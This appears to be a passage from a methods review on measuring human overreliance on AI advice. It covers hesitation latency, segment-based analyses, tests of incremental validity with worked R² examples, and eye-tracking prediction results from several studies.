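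A long hesitation latency is usually taken as a sign that someone distrusts advice, but in the study by Liu and colleagues, long pauses went with more acceptance of wrong advice. They interpret this as doubt that people failed to act on. People noticed that something might be wrong, questioned the model and then accepted its answer. One participant explained their disagreement to the model and reported that "it convinced me". A bank that treated hesitation as healthy scepticism could overlook the officers who most needed help.

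This evidence is limited, though, because the pattern comes from nine people in one task and appeared only when the researchers used 50-second segments. The software recorded any three seconds without input as idle time, whether the person was thinking, reading or distracted. The researchers suggest that time pressure or low motivation could also explain why people didn't check the answer elsewhere.

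There are also reasons for caution about the other patterns. Each 50-second segment starts one second after the previous one, so a 15-minute task yields about 850 overlapping segments from one person. A large group of segments may therefore represent only a few people. If segments from the same person were in both the data used to find the groups and the data used to check them, the check would be too easy to pass.

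The analysis produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed the researchers' checks and 18 were linked to clearly high or low overreliance. One check required that scores in the two datasets not differ significantly, which is weak evidence that they were similar. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

### Testing what a signal adds

Even a signal that predicts behaviour may be unnecessary if a questionnaire predicts it as well. To test incremental validity, researchers first predict the outcome from the questionnaire alone, then add the signal and see how much the prediction improves:

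- Step 1: acceptance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × trust rating
- Step 2: acceptance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × trust rating + *b*₂ × speed

Here speed means how quickly the officer decides. The result of interest is the increase in *R*², the share of the variation in acceptance that the equation explains. With two predictors, *R*² depends on three correlations:

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Suppose that acceptance has a correlation of .25 with both the rating and speed, and that the rating and speed have a correlation of .30 with each other. The rating alone explains 6.3% of the variation in acceptance, and the rating and speed together explain 9.6%. Speed adds 3.4 percentage points, about half of what it would explain alone. A study would need about 210 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase.

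Researchers should test whether the improvement holds for new people, and measure the signal before the outcome. For example, they can use an officer's speed on the first 100 applications to forecast how many errors the officer will accept in the next 100. Speed on the decision being predicted is of little use for a warning, because the officer has already decided by then.

A real improvement in prediction still doesn't prove that the signal captures trust that people fail to report. Suppose a single attitude that officers can report affects both their ratings and their speed, and correlates at .50 with acceptance. If the ratings have a reliability of .60 and speed has a reliability of .40, the ratings alone explain 15% of the variation in acceptance, and adding speed raises this to about 17%. Speed helps only because it is a second noisy measure of the same attitude, so asking the trust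 question twice might help just as much. To find out whether a signal adds something distinct, researchers need a more reliable questionnaire or a statistical model that corrects for measurement error.

Few studies of AI have tested whether these signals predict what people do. Merritt and colleagues found that an association test about automation improved on a questionnaire about general trust in machines, but they were predicting another trust rating. Walker and colleagues also predicted ratings, using gaze combined with skin conductance.

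Sun, Wei and colleagues came closer. They compared models that used only background information (such as age, knowledge of AI and general willingness to trust technology) with models that also used eye tracking. The table gives the median AUC across their seven kinds of model, for all claims together:

| What the models predicted | Background only | Eye tracking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported mental effort | .67 | .64 | .74 |
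| Reported confidence | .61 | .64 | .66 |
| Correct answers | .62 | .59 | .62 |

Eye tracking improved predictions of what people reported but not of whether they answered correctly. The background information didn't include a rating of trust in the AI that gave the advice, so the comparison doesn't show what eye tracking would add to such a rating.

Spillner and colleagues collected ratings and measured reliance, but their only implicit signal was people's choices. Liu and colleagues had detailed logs, a record of the errors people accepted, and a questionnaire that covered trust, but their main analysis doesn't test whether the logs predict those errors better than the questionnaire does. None of these studies tested whether a pause or a glance improves predictions of reliance on a particular system beyond what a rating of trust in that system already predicts.

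A study that did so would need many planted errors per person. With only a few, the outcome would be too noisy for either the questionnaire or the signal to predict well, and a useful signal might appear to add nothing.
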